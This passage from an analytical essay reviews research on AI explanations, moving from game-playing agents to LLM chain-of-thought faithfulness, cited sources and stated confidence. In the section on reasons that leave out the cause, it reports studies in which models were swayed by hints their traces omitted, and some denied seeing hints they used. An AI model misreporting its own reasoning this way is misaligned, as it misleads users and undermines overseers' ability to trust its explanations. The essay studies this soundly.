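Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already expected roughly what the agent would do, so looking at the display hurt them more than it helped. Suppose a player glances at the display every 20 seconds during a 15-minute build, or 45 times. If a status phrase takes two seconds to read and a decision tree takes four, the player would spend 90 seconds reading phrases or three minutes reading trees.

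| | Time spent reading | Time saved by better coordination | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, status phrase | 90 seconds | 120 seconds | 30 seconds faster |
| Novice, tree | 180 seconds | 150 seconds | 30 seconds slower |
| Expert, status phrase | 90 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds slower |

In this example, everyone learns something from the panel, but the expert still loses time because she would have avoided most of the mix-ups without it.

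The experiments cannot confirm this account, because the people whose awareness rose were viewers who did not build the house. They only had to watch, so they could study the tree without neglecting another task. A player might have ignored the tree, or might have understood the agent better but lost track of which wall came next. Asking players about both the house and the agent would show whether one kind of awareness displaced the other.

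No player studied the tree in advance and then built with the panel switched off. If the drawback comes from reading during the task, studying the tree beforehand should keep most of the benefit.

### Telling people where the system fails

Information about an AI system's weaknesses suits teams that act together over time, because a person can learn it before starting work. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) report in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* that such information helped people and an AI perform better together. In a dynamic control task, a person continually adjusts a changing process, such as keeping a chemical tank at the right temperature.

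Suppose an AI controls the tank and makes a mistake in 10% of minutes. The inflow is rising quickly in 15% of minutes, and 80% of the AI's mistakes happen then. The AI is therefore wrong in 53% of those minutes (0.08 / 0.15) and in about 2% of the others. An operator who knows this can watch the AI closely for 15% of her shift, with a chance to catch 80% of its mistakes, and spend the rest of the shift on other work.

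An explanation of a single action would be much less useful to her. If the AI opens a valve "because the temperature is two degrees below target", she has to read the message when it appears, and it sounds just as reasonable when the AI is about to overshoot. To discover the pattern, she would have to compare many such messages with what happened afterwards. Outcome feedback would help with this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which Rieger co-wrote, argues that guidance should be particularly useful when people and AI are good at different kinds of cases and people have to learn when to rely on each.

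Reasons for a single action can, however, reveal a problem nobody has listed. A warning about weaknesses covers only those the developers have found, and the experiments on spurious cues showed that developers can miss important ones. The wording of a warning may also matter. In the study by Dzindolet and colleagues, telling people why an aid might err increased their reliance on it even when this was unwarranted. "The controller responds slowly to changes" could have the same effect by making the mistakes seem understandable, whereas "take over when the inflow rises by more than 10% in a minute" gives the operator a specific action to take.

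Rieger and colleagues' result supports telling people about an AI's weaknesses, but it doesn't establish that this works better than giving reasons for individual actions. A test would have to compare the two directly, using an AI that fails predictably. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) used such an AI to suggest landing trajectories. Its design separates noticing that the suggestions are inaccurate from knowing when they fail, which an operator needs to know to decide when to take over.

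### An agent that announces its intentions

The Minecraft agent followed rules written by its designers, but many newer agents learn their behaviour by trial and error. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations from a learned agent in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks make onion soup in a cramped kitchen. One part of the agent chooses one of twelve subtasks, such as fetching an onion, and another part carries it out. The chosen subtask can therefore serve as an explanation of what the agent is doing.

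The agent reconsiders its subtask ten times a second. Eight students who tried a version that displayed every choice found the messages overwhelming. The researchers then limited messages to useful moments, such as when the player was in the agent's way, and left at least six seconds between them. In the main experiment, 38 people played four 80-second rounds with no messages, written messages or spoken messages.

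| | No messages | Written | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per round | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1–7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

The differences in score and improvement were not significant, and the experiment was so small that it could detect only large effects. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt faster, but the players with messages may have improved faster mainly because they started lower. If the scores are averages over the four rounds, a straight line through each group's results rises from about 118 to 132 points without messages, from 101 to 125 with written messages and from 99 to 133 with spoken ones. On this estimate, the players with messages had at best caught up by the last round.

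Players felt a weaker bond with the agent when its messages were spoken, and the difference was statistically significant. Fernandes and Sardinha think that a voice leads people to expect a partner that does what it says, which this agent could not do. It might announce that it was going to get an onion and abandon the plan a moment later. One player who read the messages noticed this and began watching what the agent did instead. Others did not notice the written messages until later rounds, which may be why written messages did less harm. Players may also simply have disliked the synthetic voice. Testing an agent that spoke and kept to its announced plans would help to separate these explanations.

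The announcements were faithful because they reported the subtask the agent had selected, but people took them as statements about what would happen next. In Endsley's terms, the agent supplied information for perception, and players mistook it for projection. The Minecraft trees were more reliable for projection because the displayed rules stayed the same within each phase of the build. A separate model can also support projection. Fernandes and Sardinha describe work by Wang and colleagues, who trained a model to predict an opaque agent's next moves in the same game. Showing people these predictions improved coordination, even though the predictions came without reasons.

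Players also wanted to tell the agent what to do. One complained that it could only guess what he wanted and that he couldn't tell it to act differently. For this reason, *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) treats explanation as a two-way exchange in which people also convey their intentions to the machine. A player who could tell the agent to fetch the onions would have less need to predict its actions.

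People's beliefs about a partner can affect a team even when the partner is competent. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert posed as an AI teammate. Teams with this supposed AI did worse than all-human teams on intermediate and hard tasks, but not significantly worse on easy ones. A weaker bond with an agent could therefore affect performance as well as comfort, although the experiment did not test explanations.

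### From games to control rooms

These games require players to act while a partner is acting, but they leave out much of what makes operational work difficult. The Minecraft builders were aged 18 to 23, and the Overcooked players spent less than six minutes with their agent. Players lost seconds or points when they made a mistake, and they had one partner and one task.

Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025) come closer to an operator's workload, although they used a simulation in which mistakes couldn't hurt anyone. Their 30 participants handled several drone command tasks at once, with support from an explainable AI at the first level, while the researchers varied the workload and task priority.

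Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster report in *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* that electricity grid operators already have AI decision tools in their control rooms, including GridOptions at the transmission company TenneT. Wind and solar power have made congestion more frequent and safety margins narrower, and operators have to gather information from several separate systems. Another panel of explanations would compete with those systems for the operators' attention.

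Operators also work with the same tool for months or years, so most will come to resemble the Minecraft experts, who did better without a running commentary. An update can change the tool's behaviour and make their knowledge out of date. The National Academies call for research on ways to tell people quickly how and when an AI's behaviour has changed. Experienced operators might benefit more from a short notice after each update than from an explanation of every action. Testing this would require following the same operators through at least one update.

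## Explanations written by language models

The Overcooked agent's messages named the subtasks it had selected. A large language model (LLM) instead writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, by repeatedly predicting what text comes next, and this process does not guarantee that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

Users may see four kinds of supporting material. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked people whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The correct answer is no, and a model could support it in any of these ways:

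| Material | Example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Justification after the answer | "No. Brazil has 213 million of the continent's 440 million people." | Check the facts and whether they support the answer |
| Reasoning trace before the answer | Find both populations, divide one by the other, compare the result with two-thirds | Follow the steps and look for a mistake |
| Cited sources | Links to population tables | Open them and compare |
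| Stated confidence | "I am fairly sure", or 85% | Decide how carefully to check the answer |

A reasoning trace, often called a chain of thought, can influence a model's answer because each new word depends on the words before it, whereas a justification written after the answer cannot. But a model may also favor a particular answer from the start and write steps that lead to it. Lanham and colleagues tested how much answers depend on the trace by cutting traces short or inserting mistakes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found this dependence varied substantially between tasks.

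### Reasons that leave out the cause

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a study by Lindsey and colleagues of how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They examined the model's internal activity and found that it partly used something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. People usually explain addition this way, and the model learned to write from people's texts.

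Looking inside a model is difficult, so most researchers change the prompt instead and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a bank tests a language model that recommends loan decisions. The model recommends approval, but switches to refusal when the bank adds a note that the branch manager expects the application to fail. An explanation that cites only the applicant's debt ratio leaves out the note that caused the change, even if the debt figure is correct.

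Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran tests of this kind on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, described by Barez and colleagues, the researchers ordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, and the models then often chose that position even when it was wrong. Biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the models' explanations gave reasons for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

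Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long trace before answering, can also leave out what influenced their answers. Chen and co-authors (2025) added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some models used a hint but wrote that they had seen none.

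Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the trace acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The result also depends on who or what judges the traces. When Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same cases, their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so the high figures don't establish that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

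For ordinary users, the more important result may be that a keyword search found the acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answer texts. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress it. A simpler possibility is that answers are shorter and leave out most of the trace. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

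*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. For instance, a remark that a professor favours option C might lead a model to work through the arguments for C, which might then produce the answer. The trace would report real steps but omit the remark that prompted them. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, and they require a trace to record only the causally important computations. By that standard, the trace should still include the professor's opinion, because the answer would have been different without it.

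Many researchers still rely on chains of thought as true accounts of a model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved chains of thought, and estimated that 21.7% depended on this assumption. Among the papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did. Some lay users make the same assumption. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, nine took its responses as at least partly describing how it had reached its answers, especially when the responses included sources or step-by-step solutions.

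### Explanations compared with search results

An explanation that misdescribes the model may still contain facts that help a reader judge the answer. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this with 80 online workers, who each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. Some participants received ten Wikipedia passages, and others received an explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from the same passages.

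People judged 59% of claims correctly without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. The explanation was much quicker to read than the passages. But these averages combine very different results for claims ChatGPT judged correctly and claims it got wrong.

| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | – |
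| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| One explanation for the claim and one against | 73% | 56% | – |

People given a wrong explanation did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed a difference. Those who did catch a mistake most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself.

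ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. Assuming the accuracies in the table stayed the same, explanations would beat passages only if the model were right more than about 70% of the time. Today's models would probably exceed that on these claims, but readers of their explanations might still have trouble catching the remaining errors.

Presenting both sides reduced overreliance but led to more errors on the claims ChatGPT had judged correctly. The approach resembles Miller's proposal to give evidence for and against each option, but a language model can invent the evidence. For example, for a false claim that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers, ChatGPT's supporting text repeated the error, while its opposing text correctly ranked him fifth. Each group had only 16 people, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

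Wrong AI advice can do harm even without an explanation. In five experiments with 3,132 people, access to mostly wrong AI answers nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*).

### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues separated the effects of explanations and sources in a pre-registered experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight factual questions after seeing a response from an invented LLM called Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot study had answered correctly, and made Theta right half the time. Each response came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

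| Theta's response | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people rely on Theta appropriately, increasing agreement with its right answers and reducing agreement with its wrong ones.

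Which version is best overall depends on how often the model is right. Adding an explanation to the sources raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 when Theta was wrong. At these rates, the explanation raises average accuracy if the model is right more than about 57% of the time. A company that measures average accuracy would usually include explanations, even though they make the model's mistakes harder to catch.

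Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One gave yes as the answer to the question about Brazil, but put the country's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time after a contradictory explanation, compared with 16.7% after a consistent one. However, only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planted them, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons. As models improve, their explanations may also contain fewer contradictions to alert readers.

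Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link to a source. The next comparison covers only the cases in which Theta was wrong.

| Sources | Accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|
| None offered | 19.5% |
| Offered, none opened | 24.2% |
| Offered, at least one opened | 37.0% |

This fits the idea that sources mainly help readers who open them. By a rough calculation, the 4.7-point advantage of seeing links without opening any could be due to chance. But participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with, so we can't tell from the table how much reading helped them. Randomly assigning some people to read a source before answering would be a firmer test.

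Unopened links may also do harm. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, and some participants wrote that links alone made a response more credible. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but LLM applications sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support the answer, and readers can't tell unless they open the links.

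Si and colleagues displayed the text of their Wikipedia passages, so people did not have to click through to a source. Reading the passages took two and a half times as long as reading an explanation, and people were still right only 54% of the time on the claims ChatGPT got wrong. For 18.5% of the claims, the ten passages did not contain all the necessary evidence.

### Length and stated confidence

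A reader without time to check the sources might look for signs of how confident the model is. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can often measure this confidence from the probability the model assigns to each option, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read LLM explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was correct.

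They compared these estimates with the models' own probabilities using two measures. The calibration gap is the difference in how well each set matches the models' actual accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well each set separates right answers from wrong ones.

People who read the models' default explanations overestimated the answers' accuracy, and their judgments separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal probabilities did. The researchers then had the models rewrite their explanations at three lengths and with three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. People overestimated accuracy less and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when the wording matched the model's internal probability, so that an unsure model's explanation opened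 with an expression of doubt.

The researchers used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time. A participant who knew that LLMs usually do better would reasonably have overestimated their accuracy here. This objection applies less to the results on length and wording, because they come from comparing versions of the explanation.

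To make the model's wording match its internal probability, the researchers had to read out that probability and instruct the model to express it. When a chatbot writes "I am certain" unprompted, a user can't assume that the words reflect this probability.

Making LLM explanations more persuasive does not seem to improve people's decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), LLM explanations appeared to increase average reliance on an AI's predictions without a meaningful gain in accuracy or calibration. People given persuasive explanations took longer to decide, and fewer of them outperformed the AI.

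### Visual puzzles and law school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared explanations directly with stated probabilities and got opposite results on two tasks. They paid their participants, university students in science and engineering, for each correct answer.

The first task used RAVEN matrices, puzzles in which a person works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing panel from eight options. In an initial study, 27 students answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer at each stage. The explanation was either text written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map.

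| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved accuracy without raising confidence. The explanation then raised confidence without improving accuracy.

In Cohen and colleagues' second study, 100 students in five groups each worked on ten puzzles. The AI was right about six and wrong about four. With an LLM explanation, students agreed with 84.2% of the AI's right answers and replaced 16.2% of its wrong answers with the correct one. When they instead saw the probability of each option, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%.

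The gap in recovery is based on small counts, 13 recoveries against 30, out of 80 opportunities in each group. Across the four groups with AI help, neither recovery (p = .055) nor overall accuracy differed significantly.

Even a significant difference would not have isolated the effect of the explanation, because the groups saw answers from different systems. Claude produced the explanations and the answers they supported, while DCNet, a neural network trained on these puzzles, produced the probabilities. DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to spot. It also often spread its probabilities across several options, which may have pointed students towards a good second choice. That would have been valuable, because students working alone solved only 24.6% of the puzzles.

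The third study gave 80 students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, again six right and four wrong. The expert explanations came from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LLM explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
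| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the LLM explanations did best on every measure, and only the students who saw them were more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. These students were also significantly more accurate than each of the other groups. The evidence on recovery is weaker than it appears, because the paper reports the same test statistic (22.30) for recovery as for accuracy, probably by mistake. A rough calculation from the recovery rates, treating all 320 decisions as independent, gives a statistic of about 7 and a p-value of about .07. The clearer benefit is that students accepted far more of the AI's right answers.

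This is still one of the most favourable results for explanations in any controlled experiment. But no group answered the LSAT questions alone, so the study can't establish complementary performance. It is also unclear why the results reversed. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem better than a visual one. However, the models changed too, and ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on the LSAT. That would make those probabilities a poor guide, because a stated probability can help a reader catch mistakes only if it tends to be lower when the model is wrong.

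### Finding a mistake in the steps

A reasoning trace gives readers more places to look for a mistake than a short justification does. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats for GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logic problems. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes. Each participant checked one problem in all six formats, and the researchers had inserted an error into some of these versions.

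| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct traces | Located the inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Reusable template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

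The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors. Plain steps were the best, and participants also rated them the easiest to understand. This may be because a plan adds text to read without adding anything to check.

The false alarm rates are uncertain because they are based on few judgements. Each format had at most 50, split between correct and faulty traces, and rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would result from 2 false alarms in 26 and 5 in 24. The paper's main results include no significance tests for these differences. The gap in locating errors between plain steps and plans is much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

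Lim and colleagues also argue that people misjudge which format helps them, because the series of smaller problems got the most votes for making errors easy to locate but had the most false alarms. Yet participants located 90.5% of the errors in that format, the second-best result, so their votes were roughly accurate.

### Whether a faithful explanation would be enough

If every trace were faithful and reported all the important causes of an answer, readers would catch some mistakes they now miss. For example, if the loan model's trace included "the branch manager expects refusal", the officer would know that the recommendation was based partly on something unrelated to the applicant's ability to repay.

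Even with a faithful explanation, a reader would miss mistakes whose causes look reasonable. A model might incorrectly rank Joe Torre third among baseball managers, use that ranking in its answer and faithfully report that it did. A reader who doesn't know the ranking would have no more reason to reject the answer than she had without the explanation. To catch the mistake, she would need to check the ranking in a source.

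Faithfulness is not always necessary either. A reader can sometimes check an answer without knowing how the AI found it, as with the route in Fok and Weld's maze. Similarly, people could use the contradiction about Brazil's population to spot a wrong answer without knowing how the LLM had produced it.

Faithfulness matters most when the question is how the model reached its answer. The refused applicant may want to know whether the bank treated her fairly, and checking her debt figure won't reveal that the manager's note decided the outcome. Until traces reliably show such influences, the bank would have to test for them by running the same file through the model without the note.
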